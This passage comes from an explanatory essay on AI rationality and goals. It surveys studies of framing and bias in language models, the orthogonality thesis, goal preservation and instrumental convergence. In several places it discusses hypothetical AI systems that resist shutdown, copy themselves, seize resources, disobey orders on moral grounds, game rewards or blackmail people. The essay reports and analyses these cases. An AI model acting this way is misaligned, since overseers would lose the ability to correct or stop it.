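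Most of the detailed analysis used Qwen-3-4B, a small model with about four billion adjustable numbers, so the findings may not apply to larger systems. The researchers offered it choices between a sure sum and a gamble, such as $20 for certain or a 40 percent chance of $55. That gamble pays 0.4 × $55 = $22 on average, so someone who cares only about the average should take it. If the prize is $45, the average falls to $18 and the sure $20 is better. With thinking on, and with no instruction to maximise money, the model switched sharply from one option to the other at about the point where the gamble's average equalled the sure sum. It weighted outcomes close to their stated probabilities and showed little of the loss aversion common in people.

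On other tasks, its choices were odder. It almost always avoided gambles with unknown odds. It priced objects lower when selling than when buying, the reverse of the usual human pattern. It also accepted less extra money for a longer wait, although a version twice the size didn't make that mistake.

Tak and colleagues then induced fear in two ways. They either prompted the model to pretend to be afraid or altered its internal activity in a direction they had linked to fearful text. With the fear prompt, the model almost never gambled, however good the odds, while an anger prompt made it gamble more, even when the gamble paid less on average. Altering the internal activity had milder effects, and the model's choices still depended on the payoffs.

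The model's scores on the four conditions fell only modestly in either case. Like the two walkers who disagreed about the umbrella, the frightened and unfrightened versions made different choices, but neither was much less consistent than the other. But the prompted fear was partly a performance. The model often begins its written reasoning by noting that the user wants it to act afraid, then works out what a frightened person would choose.

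A model's written reasoning doesn't always match its answer either. In one example from the study, a model choosing between $20 and $30 reasons that an AI can't receive money, concludes that it is "Indifferent", and then answers that it prefers the $30.

### Wording and context

Framing is the effect of wording on choice. Suppose a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to choose the first programme. If they are told instead that 400 people will certainly die under it, they tend to choose the second.

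In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave problems like this to six models that answered without reasoning first. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time when the problem was worded in terms of gains, and 38 percent of the time when it was worded in terms of losses. The gap between the two wordings ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points across the six models. It shrank in every model when they could read two cards of extra information, but GPT-4o-mini's gap rose back to 66 points when it could read four. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so part of the improvement may come from the cards' content and not from more careful thought.

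In the largest of these studies, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models about 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one, such as ordinary and fancy jam. Before each choice, the model might read a sentence suggesting an indulgent purchase ("a reasonable treat") or a practical one. Every model chose the premium product more often after an indulgent cue. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose it after an indulgent cue as after a practical one.

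The researchers also examined whether context changed the models' choices for the same reason that it changes people's. On the theory they were testing, a person in an indulgent frame of mind cares more about quality and less about price. They varied prices and descriptions slightly and estimated how much weight each model gave them. The sentences that influence people also influenced the models, but mostly not in the same way. Only 26 percent of the combinations of model and cue showed both shifts in the human direction, while 12 percent showed the opposite of both and 62 percent showed one without the other.

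Bigger models weren't reliably less susceptible to context. Among the Qwen models, the two larger ones reacted less than the two smaller ones, but in Google's Gemma family the largest model reacted about three times as strongly as the smallest. Switching on step-by-step reasoning in the four Qwen models didn't reduce the effect, and it made the effect stronger in two of them.

Sun and colleagues do not think the choices were incoherent. Every model they could analyse in this way responded sensibly to price and quality. Doubling the relative price of the premium product reduced its share by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised it by 44. Some of the cues also carry information. A shop assistant who hears that a customer wants a treat would reasonably suggest the fancy jam, and the researchers raise the possibility that models infer what the user wants. The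 gift card cue comes closest to being irrelevant, since the shopper keeps any unspent balance either way. It had the smallest effect, but the premium share was still 36 percent higher than with the matching practical cue.

### Copying human mistakes

Language models that learn from human writing could learn human errors too. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) studied how this happens in two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B.

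In one experiment, researchers invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that the two were worth exactly the same and that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This preference shows only that people like having more money, but both models then favoured offers in Tenits. In a related experiment, people did prefer the less valuable offer in one of the currencies. The models followed that preference in 37.5 percent of runs when doing so cost nothing and in 17 percent when it halved the expected winnings. So the models gave some weight to the money, but not enough to stop copying people's preference altogether.

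In another experiment, the models read about people deciding whether to accept a coin toss that could win them $6 or lose them a smaller or larger sum. When these people turned down favourable tosses, the models turned down more of them too. The models copied people just as much when the story described 43 participants as when it described 10,583, although the smaller sample is much weaker evidence of how people in general behave.

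The researchers also gave the models summaries of real scientific papers that treat loss aversion as a bias. Without a summary, GPT-4o weighed losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains. This figure rose to 1.79 after a summary reporting that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily, and was 1.04 after a summary reporting almost no loss aversion. Qwen2.5-72B's weighting shifted in the same direction but much less.

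This is the main evidence that models copy a bias even when the text labels it as one, but the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that behaved like the people in the paper was arguably following instructions. The coin-toss experiment, as the researchers describe it, doesn't have this problem, but it didn't call the behaviour a bias. The researchers also found that having GPT-4o decide on all the coin tosses together partly fixed the copying. The story then affected its answers only where the possible loss equalled the possible gain, so copying cost nothing on average.

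### Near-optimal gamblers

Other experiments make models look much more rational than people. Li and colleagues divided 360 people among three psychological tests and gave the same tests to five models. One test was the Iowa gambling task, with new wording and payoffs to make it harder for models to rely on remembered descriptions. All five models scored better than the human players, and four scored close to standard algorithms for this kind of problem.

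In the second test, players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, one of which hid a gold coin. They guessed the colour of that box and chose how much to stake on the guess. The models almost always picked the more common colour, while people often did not when the split was close. Three models scored better than people, GPT-4o scored about the same, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored worse because it staked so little. In the third test, players had to notice when a hidden rule for sorting cards had changed.

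"Near-optimal" here means close to the best possible score, but a player might also care about avoiding large losses. With six boxes of one colour and four of the other, people staked about a quarter of their points, and they staked more as the odds improved. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini staked about 90 percent whatever the odds. If a player has 100 points and a correct guess wins the stake, staking 90 gains 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 90 = 18 points on average, while staking 25 gains 5. But the player who stakes 90 loses nearly everything four times in ten. Someone who dislikes that risk can sensibly stake less and accept a lower average score.

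### Why the tests disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from whether models reason before answering. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models' choices between gambles with those an agent that always takes the higher average payoff would make. Among the leading commercial models, the correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for reasoning models and below 0.5 for conversational ones. The reasoning models were also little affected by the order of the options or by whether the wording was about gains or losses. Where the study could compare versions of the same open model, training in mathematical reasoning seemed to make the difference. The six models with large framing gaps in Chandramouli and Gernand's study all answered without reasoning, as did the two that reproduced human mistakes.

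Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because it made no reliable difference to context effects in the shopping study. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, got a similar result with 30 short stories about management decisions, each in a neutral version and a version designed to trigger a known bias. Two of the models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, were also among the reasoning models that had chosen well between gambles. GPT-5.1's answers shifted between the two versions by about 30 percent of the answer scale with reasoning on, and by about 24 percent with it off. Across the four model families, reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts, and longer reasoning didn't reduce the bias.

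The biases also mostly differed from human ones. Only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, went in the usual human direction. On framing, the models reliably leaned the opposite way from people. Each bias had only five stories, so the results for single biases are rough. GPT-5.1 wrote very little reasoning whatever limit Kraishan set, so the experiment gives little evidence about what it would do if it reasoned for much longer.

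The kind of question probably matters most. When a gamble has stated odds, a model can calculate the answer, and once it does, the wording makes no difference, because 200 saved out of 600 is the same as 400 dead. No calculation shows which jam to buy or how much to trust a struggling project. The model has to weigh considerations that have no numbers attached, and a suggestive phrase can influence how it weighs them. This would explain why mathematical training helps so much with gambles and why reasoning helps so little elsewhere, though none of these studies tested the explanation directly.

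Researchers also measure rationality in different ways. *Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark drawn from six fields. Larger models scored higher overall, although the models tested are now old. One part of the benchmark uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. When the game is played once or a fixed number of times, the benchmark counts betrayal as rational. When the game has no fixed end, it rewards players who cooperate well, because in theory cooperation can be the better strategy when there is always a next round. A model that generally cooperates will therefore look irrational in the first kind of game and rational in the second.

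### How far the premise holds

In the machines people now worry about, it is mainly the parts that work by logic. Language models can follow logical arguments, and when they reason before answering, they come close to maximising average payoffs in gambles with stated odds. But an irrelevant number or different wording can still change their answers, and they sometimes copy human mistakes. The most recent models in these studies date from 2026, so these weaknesses are not limited to old systems.

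The evidence doesn't fit another assumption of the clash claim, that machines are guided by logic and people by feeling. The models learned from human writing and often respond to the same cues as people. Where they differ, they aren't always more logical, as with the model that priced objects lower when selling than when buying.

Later systems could be more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the mathematics of rational choice to train models as well as to test them. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and, when asked separately, a 50 percent chance of no rain. A bettor could sell it a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if it stays dry for 50 cents. The bettor collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever the weather, a guaranteed profit of 10 cents on tickets with a combined face value of $2, or 5 cents per dollar.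 Developers could use that figure as a training penalty to push it towards zero, without knowing the true chance of rain. Similar measures exist for choices between goods and between investments.

Andrews does not report trying the proposal, but he cites several studies in which training made models' probabilities more consistent, so it is realistic. Consistency in these tests may not carry over to every kind of question, judging by the reasoning models' answers to the management stories.

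Even if a model reasoned with perfect consistency, that would tell us little about whether it would clash with human values. A model that gave a 1 percent chance of rain and a 99 percent chance of a dry day during a monsoon would not be penalized for inconsistency, because the two probabilities add up to 100 percent. Consistent choices can also serve almost any goal. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have whichever attitude to risk they specified, and it then chose accordingly. Andrews warns that a model could satisfy every condition of expected utility theory and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

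## Does better reasoning lead to better goals?

Many people expect that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to notice if its goals were terrible, and would change them. If they are right, the goals claim is wrong in its first premise, that skill at reasoning does not determine what an agent ultimately wants.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom called this premise the orthogonality thesis, after the geometric term for lines that meet at right angles. He imagined a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claimed that more or less every point on it represents an agent that could exist. Intelligence in his sense can serve any goal, so a brilliant machine's only goal could be to count the grains of sand on an island.

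The thesis needs the words "more or less". Stuart Armstrong defended it in *General Purpose Intelligence* but admitted that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that took twenty years to check what its goal was could do little to pursue it. He therefore set aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complicated to use. He argued that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

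His argument begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that nobody could build because it would need unlimited computing power. AIXI gets as much as it can of whatever reward we connect to it, and its method is the same whether the reward is for curing diseases or for counting sand. We can still imagine AIXI trying to design a sand-counting machine that could work in our world. If it would succeed, then a highly intelligent sand-counter is possible, even if nobody ever makes one.

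Armstrong argues that anyone who rejects the thesis must believe that, for some goals, a determined human society with a million years and huge resources could not design an efficient machine to pursue them. They must also believe that the society could not pursue such a goal efficiently itself, because a well-organised society is also a kind of agent. This is hard to believe, since people will do almost anything if the payment or the threat is large enough.

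But people who count sand under threat do it to survive, not for its own sake. Their case shows that intelligent beings can work towards any goal, which is not quite the same as having it as a final goal. Armstrong's survey of human variety helps more. It includes religious saints, serial killers, and the many people who once enjoyed watching public executions. If even one person has ever wanted something for its own sake, then a being with human-level intelligence can want it that way, and Armstrong sees no reason why a machine could not.

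*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. In the weak form, for more or less any pairing of an intelligence level with a final goal, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. In the strong form, they are compatible in every environment. Armstrong's argument supports the weak form. The strong form is doubtful because other agents may reward an agent for having some goals and punish it for having others.

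Neither form of the thesis implies anything about how likely a given pairing of intelligence and goals is. Any height can go with any hair colour, but we can't work out from that how many tall redheads there are. Developers also don't pick goals at random. Armstrong notes that a particular team will build the first advanced machines with particular methods and will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is useful to them mainly as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals. Bostrom adds that the thesis doesn't make it easy to give a machine the goal we want, even if we know how to make it intelligent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis in a similarly modest way, to argue that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. It concludes that we shouldn't be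 extremely confident that the system does before we release it.

To predict a machine's goals, we have to look at how it got them. Bostrom suggests asking what its designers were trying to achieve and how competent they were. If the machine is a digital copy of a person's brain, we can ask what that person wanted.

### Can a machine question its own goal?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the orthogonality thesis is true but that people misuse it. They set out the usual argument for danger like this:

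1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could bring about the end of humanity.

One objection is that the argument's conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. In the premise about goals, it means only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that someone else has set.

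Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second looks false to them, because people can think about their goals and sometimes give them up, and a machine with all our abilities and more should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. Programs already play the board game Go far better than any human, and they threaten nobody because they process only what happens on the board. To be dangerous, a Go program would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or ways of bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could do this would not also consider whether winning mattered.

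Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, a Go program. People who believe in the danger suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon consider this limit arbitrary.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the machine could think about all of these statements without having to accept them. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is green cheese, because that is false. The machine would also judge it false that killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal, if its only measure of "bad" is fewer victories at Go and the number of victories stays the same. If we told it that "bad" means "against the Ten Commandments",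 it might agree that killing everyone is bad but do it anyway, because it cares about Go and not about the Commandments.

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent could have. Müller and Cannon wrote that it denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, but an agent may reflect on its goal for as long as it likes and still keep it.

Häggström also explained why a machine would probably keep its goal. Suppose it wants only to maximise the number of paperclips, then considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Because it hasn't changed its goal yet, it judges both options by how many paperclips they would produce. Caring about ecosystems would normally lead it to make fewer paperclips, so it keeps its original goal. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, since an agent will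 drop an instrumental goal as soon as it finds a better means.

People reason in the same way about what they care about most. In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) asks us to imagine a pill that would make us stop caring about babies and perhaps start to enjoy killing them. We would refuse it, even if we were offered a reward and were certain to face no consequences, because we would judge it by the feelings we have now, as the machine judges ecosystems by paperclips. She argues from this that a machine that really identified with human-friendly values would choose to keep them. Goal preservation would therefore protect good goals as well as bad ones, which makes it important to get them right early.

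People do change their goals, as Müller and Cannon can point out, but their own examples of stepping back don't quite show this. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win, but the adult already wanted the child to have fun. A general may choose to lose a battle in order to win the war. In both cases a person gives up an instrumental goal for something they wanted all along.

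A better example would be someone who grows up valuing family honour above all else and later comes to think it worthless. Häggström thinks this happens because people don't know clearly what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try out different ones and are open to influence. He may be right, but then a machine whose goals were as unclear as ours might change them too. His paperclip maximiser has one clear goal because he defined it that way. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't see that ecosystems mattered more than paperclips, Häggström answered that a machine that switched for that reason would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. He later conceded that this answer is slightly circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

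His reply is therefore sound for an agent with a definite final goal, because thinking harder gives such an agent no reason to abandon that goal. Whether real machines will have such goals depends on how people build and train them, so philosophers can't settle the question by defining intelligence.

### When an agent would change its goal

Even a pure paperclip maximiser would sometimes rewrite its goal. In Häggström's example, a more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the maximiser and demands that it adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain, containing 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser agrees because that leads to more paperclips, which is still its goal when it makes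 the decision.

Häggström adds that the example works if the agent follows either of the two classical decision theories, but apparently not if it follows functional decision theory, a newer and disputed theory meant partly to make agents immune to blackmail.

An agent may also change its goal to make a promise believable. Miller and colleagues describe a machine that wants Alice's help and promises her a reward. To add numbers to their example, suppose the machine values her help at 10 and would lose 3 by giving the reward.

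- If the machine keeps its original goal, then once Alice has helped, it does better by cheating her, which leaves it with 10, than by paying her, which leaves it with 7. Alice foresees this and doesn't help, so the machine gets 0.
- Suppose instead that the machine first rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise costs it 5, and lets Alice see the change. Once she has helped, cheating is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and paying is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so it will pay. Alice knows this, and she helps.

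The machine ends up with 7 instead of 0, and it is better off by its original standard as well as its new one.

Miller and colleagues name three conditions for most changes of this kind. The agent must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its goals at least in part. A machine far more powerful than all others would have no such reason to change. But among many evenly matched machines, each might keep giving up a little of its original goal to get better treatment from the rest, until they all wanted nearly the same thing. What an agent ended up wanting would depend on its environment and its intelligence, which contradicts the strong form of the orthogonality thesis but not the weak form.

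Bostrom lists further exceptions. An agent might have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete part of its goal to save memory, if that part would rarely affect its choices.

Changes like these could benefit people. The paperclip maximiser in Miller and colleagues' opening story gives weight to its programmers' wishes so that they won't turn it off. But it does this because it needs their trust and they can check whether it has really changed, not because it has discovered that people matter.

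### Would a good reasoner discover morality?

Many people who expect a clever machine to be good think it would discover moral truths by reasoning. Sekatskaya compares this with mathematics, where a correct proof is correct whether a human, a machine or an alien found it. If moral truths are like mathematical ones, machines and humans might agree about morality because both had found the right answer.

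For this to make a superintelligent machine moral, Häggström argues, three things must be true:

1. There are objective moral truths, a view that philosophers call moral realism.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are. (Häggström calls this moral cognitivism, though the term usually refers to the view that moral statements can be true or false.)
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them. This is a form of moral internalism.

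He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because philosophers dispute each part and the machine needs all three. If each part had a 60 percent chance of being true, and the three were independent, the combination would have about a 22 percent chance.

According to Müller and Cannon, Immanuel Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth makes a related argument, which is roughly that all agents need freedom and well-being to act, and must therefore claim a right to them. Since the only basis for this claim is being an agent, consistency requires them to grant the same right to all other agents. Armstrong reports that the researcher András Kornai has used this argument as a starting point for work on the morality of AI.

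If Gewirth's argument worked, a machine would have to respect us or contradict itself. The doubtful step is from needing freedom to claiming a right to it. A paperclip maximiser needs freedom to make paperclips, but it can want us to leave it alone without believing that we owe it anything. It can also know that we want the same from it without contradicting itself, just as a chess player can want to win while knowing that the other player does too.

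Sekatskaya rejects the idea that knowing moral truths is enough to make an agent act on them. She allows that moral truths may exist and that machines may discover them. But we can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and we blame people for doing wrong because they could have done otherwise. So an agent might know its duty and still not do it. Hume would have agreed, since he thought reason alone could not move anyone to act.

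Bostrom goes further and argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if every fully rational agent would understand morality and obey it. A machine might be superb at planning but lack the other abilities needed to grasp moral truth, or it might grasp that truth but have another desire strong enough to outweigh it.

Some philosophers think that this concept of intelligence is too narrow. Wright and Sparks (2023) hold in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* that a machine that finds efficient means to pointless ends isn't really intelligent. Calling such a machine unintelligent would not make it any less dangerous, but Wright and Sparks also propose that designers build machines that work out for themselves which ends are good, rather than only trying to discover what people want.

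Such a machine might not do what we want. Sekatskaya argues that a moral agent has a duty to pursue the good whatever its orders, so a machine that found that its instructions conflicted with the moral truth would be obliged to disobey us. She expects one such conflict if a machine that acts on moral reasons is ordered to regard itself as a mere tool.

Häggström's example is more extreme. Suppose the moral truth is that we should create as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a machine that knew this truth and acted on it would turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom once suggested a compromise in which the machine would convert the rest of the universe but leave the Milky Way for humans and animals. We could arrange that only if we could choose the machine's values,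 and we could not choose them if knowing the moral truth forced the machine to obey it.

This is the closest a serious argument comes to the clash claim. A better reasoner would come into conflict with people because it was right about morality and they were wrong. For logic to lead to this conflict, all three of Häggström's assumptions would have to hold, and the moral truth would also have to be very different from what most people want. If the moral truth resembled ordinary decency, the machine's goals would mostly match ours.

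Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we think of a machine's goal as moving whenever the machine revises it, until it settles. According to the orthogonality thesis, it could settle almost anywhere, but if Häggström's three assumptions are true, it could settle only at the moral truth. An intermediate possibility is that there are a moderate number of places to settle, some good for us and some terrible, in which case designers would need to start a machine's goal near a good one.

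Evolution offers some reason to think that certain norms are more stable than others. Sharks and dolphins separately evolved similar shapes because both had to swim fast. Similarly, Sekatskaya argues that any social species is likely to develop a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out. But such a rule protects only group members. She asks why a machine that no longer needed people would keep a moral sense that included them. She answers that it might if it truly identified with those values, but won't if we impose them by force. The first condition depends on the machine preserving its goals, so it must already have the right values before it becomes powerful.

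### Machines that take instructions literally

Another common fear is that a machine will do exactly what we say rather than what we mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It reads all the medical literature and thinks of millions of untested compounds within hours. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because testing the compounds on everybody is the fastest way to find a cure. The machine hasn't made a medical mistake, but its goal was only to find a cure quickly and left out everything else people care about.

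Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that stories like this contradict themselves. His main example is a machine with the goal of maximising human happiness. It decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure and reward. His objection goes like this:

1. The machine is superintelligent, so it knows that its concepts are vague, its information may be out of date and its reasoning can go wrong.
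2. Its programmers protest that forcing people onto a drip is not what they meant by happiness.
3. This is strong evidence that something has gone wrong in the machine's reasoning or design.
4. The machine carries on as though its conclusion could not be mistaken.

Loosemore calls the assumption behind the fourth step the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks no coherent mind could hold it while knowing its own limits. He predicts that a machine that somehow started out with the doctrine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

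He blames the scenarios on an outdated picture of AI, in which a machine turns facts into neat statements, reasons from them by fixed rules and pursues a goal written in the same form. He prefers a design in which many simple parts adjust to one another until they roughly satisfy a large number of weak constraints, so that no single rule could force an absurd conclusion. He counted about seven billion working examples of general intelligence of this second type, all of them humans, and none of the logical type. Today's neural networks are much closer to his preferred design than to the one he criticised.

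*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong post that set off a long discussion with Loosemore, replies that the doctrine is unnecessary. The machine can believe the protest, update all its conclusions, and learn that its programmers regard the goal as a mistake. But its goal is to make people happy, not to do what its programmers want, so this knowledge gives it no reason to stop.

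People can likewise understand where a desire came from, or what it was "for", without losing it. We probably enjoy sugar because it was a scarce and useful source of energy for our ancestors, but learning this doesn't make anyone dislike dessert, even if they already eat more sugar than is good for them.

One participant in the discussion compared two goals a machine might have. The first is to make human brain chemistry match a set of stored examples. Arguments about true happiness or human rights can't affect a machine with that goal, because they aren't about brain chemistry. The second is to do whatever the programmers say will make people happy. A machine with that goal would treat the programmers' protest as evidence that it had misunderstood them and change its plan, but it would still ignore a plea to listen to the rest of humanity instead.

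Loosemore rejected the reply, saying he had defined the doctrine to cover exactly this machine, which sees that its plan is foolish and goes ahead anyway. He argued that such a machine would behave so erratically that it would never learn enough to outsmart anyone. He also asked why final goals should be exempt from correction when a sensible machine revises its instrumental goals all the time.

The answer to his question is that an agent can test an instrumental goal against its final goal, but has nothing further to test the final goal against. His point about learning is also weak. Knowledge of the world is useful for almost any goal, so a machine with a bad goal has as much reason to learn as a machine with a good one. His critics are right about contradiction, but another participant observed that goal stability depends on how the machine is built. Stability is easiest to imagine in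 a machine with a separate, fixed statement of its final goal, and critics of the "knows but doesn't care" argument can fairly ask whether real machines will have one.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) argues that Russell's story is plausible if developers have to write a machine's goal into it as a simple formula, but that language models learn what people mean from vast amounts of text. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and said that the purpose of a cure was to save lives and end suffering.

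Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. In one simulated environment, researchers rewarded an agent when it saw few dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests when placed in an environment with plenty of keys. But these were simple systems, and Thorstad thinks broad training makes such errors rarer and less extreme. He argues that no known example comes close to the misalignment that would lead to catastrophe.

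Thorstad's test is good evidence that a language model won't read an instruction as literally as Russell's machine does, but it is weaker evidence about the model's goals. Russell's machine has curing cancer as its final goal, whereas Thorstad put that aim in a prompt, which the model interpreted using the dispositions its training had already given it. The equivalent question for a language model is whether its training produced the dispositions its developers wanted. A model that knows what they wanted could describe the right behaviour whether or not it has those dispositions. The "knowing" half of the dispute is now largely settled, since language models do know what we mean, but we can find out whether they will act on it only by watching what they do.

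### Does intelligence bring values with it?

Thorstad thinks language models pick up moral understanding along with everything else they learn. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) claims more generally that no intelligence in the real world could work without values.

His argument starts from the number of possibilities that any agent faces. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe. Outside chess, the number of possibilities has no limit. An agent therefore has to ignore almost everything and attend to what is relevant, a difficulty researchers call the frame problem.

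Heylighen thinks that living things use their values to solve the problem. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignores the background. What an organism learns depends on what it needs, so knowledge and values evolved together, and evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". A machine whose only goal is to maximise paperclips would have to list everything that might get in the way, from termites to sunspots, and would never finish.

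Heylighen argues that language models avoid the problem because the human writing they learn from contains people's values as well as their knowledge. He says that a model asked for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible will think of machinery and materials, and that there is zero chance it will propose using human bodies. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

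He distinguishes their values from ours, however. Organisms have to keep themselves alive, and natural selection gave them drives. Language models have only "acquired preferences", which come from human writing and people's ratings of their answers. He therefore expects them to have no wish to dominate anyone, and worries more that they will flatter their users.

Heylighen's own chess example counts against the general claim. Chess programs beat every human player without examining every possible sequence of moves and without sharing any human values. Stockfish's judgement of which positions are promising is a value in Heylighen's broad sense, since it determines what matters to the program, but its only goal is to win at chess. The frame problem may show that a capable agent needs some sense of relevance, but it doesn't show that this sense must include concern for people, so it doesn't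 refute the weak form of the orthogonality thesis.

Heylighen's case is stronger as a claim about what is likely. The orthogonality thesis does not settle which goals a trained machine will probably have, and a machine that gets its abilities from human writing will plausibly get many human values from it too. This helps explain why GPT-4o gave Thorstad such a sensible answer.

But human writing also contains much fraud, cruelty and revenge. Heylighen thinks the texts are highly unlikely to include criminal plans, which is hard to believe because they include crime novels. A model learns to continue those stories too, so its behaviour depends on the context and on its later training. He also accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, so the risk isn't zero, and he wants developers to train models against such steps.

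Later training can also change the preferences a model took from human writing, as Buchanan and Foster showed for attitudes to risk. Heylighen accepts that systems trained on rewards can find ways to score well without doing what their designers intended. The more a model's behaviour comes from this kind of training, the less we can infer about its goals from its origins in human writing.

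## Why agents with different goals may seek the same means

A machine with a strange goal need not trouble anyone. If its only goal is to count the grains of sand on an island, people could let it use the island. The goals claim therefore needs its second premise, that agents with different final goals may need the same means. Researchers have defended this premise with simple examples and theorems, and philosophers have questioned how much either proves.

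### Survival, resources and open options

Stuart Russell, who imagined the machine that gives everyone tumours, also imagined a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, and that is enough to give it a reason to survive:

1. The robot's final goal is that its owner gets coffee.
2. If someone switches the robot off on the way, it won't deliver the coffee.
3. So the robot is more likely to reach its goal if it stays on.
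4. So it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch the coffee while it is off. Staying on is a means to its goal, as car keys are for a shopper driving to the store, and the reason disappears once the owner has the coffee.

Omohundro (2008) had already made this argument about a chess-playing robot. He wrote that, without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains that the robot would resist being turned off because it can't play chess while it is off. Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to friends, while adults at his lectures had angrily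 disputed it.

The steps are sound, but the robot's reason to avoid being switched off may be weak. Suppose the robot has a 90 percent chance of delivering the coffee if it stays on. If nobody else will bring any, switching it off lowers the chance of delivery from 90 percent to zero. If a second robot would take over with an 85 percent chance of success, the chance falls by only 5 percentage points. Resisting would then be a mistake if a struggle would spill the coffee more than about 6 percent of the time. Bostrom makes a similar point about software that can copy itself, which has little need to protect any one copy as long as something with the same goal carries on.

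Bostrom argues that agents with different goals may all seek resources, because almost any project takes matter, energy and time. As technology improves, an agent can turn these into more kinds of things and get more of them more easily. Even an agent with a modest goal may then keep acquiring resources indefinitely. In his example, an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check and recheck that there are 32.

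Suppose the agent is 99 percent sure of its count and each check removes 99 percent of the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.0099 to the probability of success, and the second adds 0.000099. With no penalty for checking, the agent will keep checking forever, but a penalty of 0.001 per check will make it stop after the first. A small penalty is therefore enough to stop the checking, but someone has to make sure that the agent's goal includes it.

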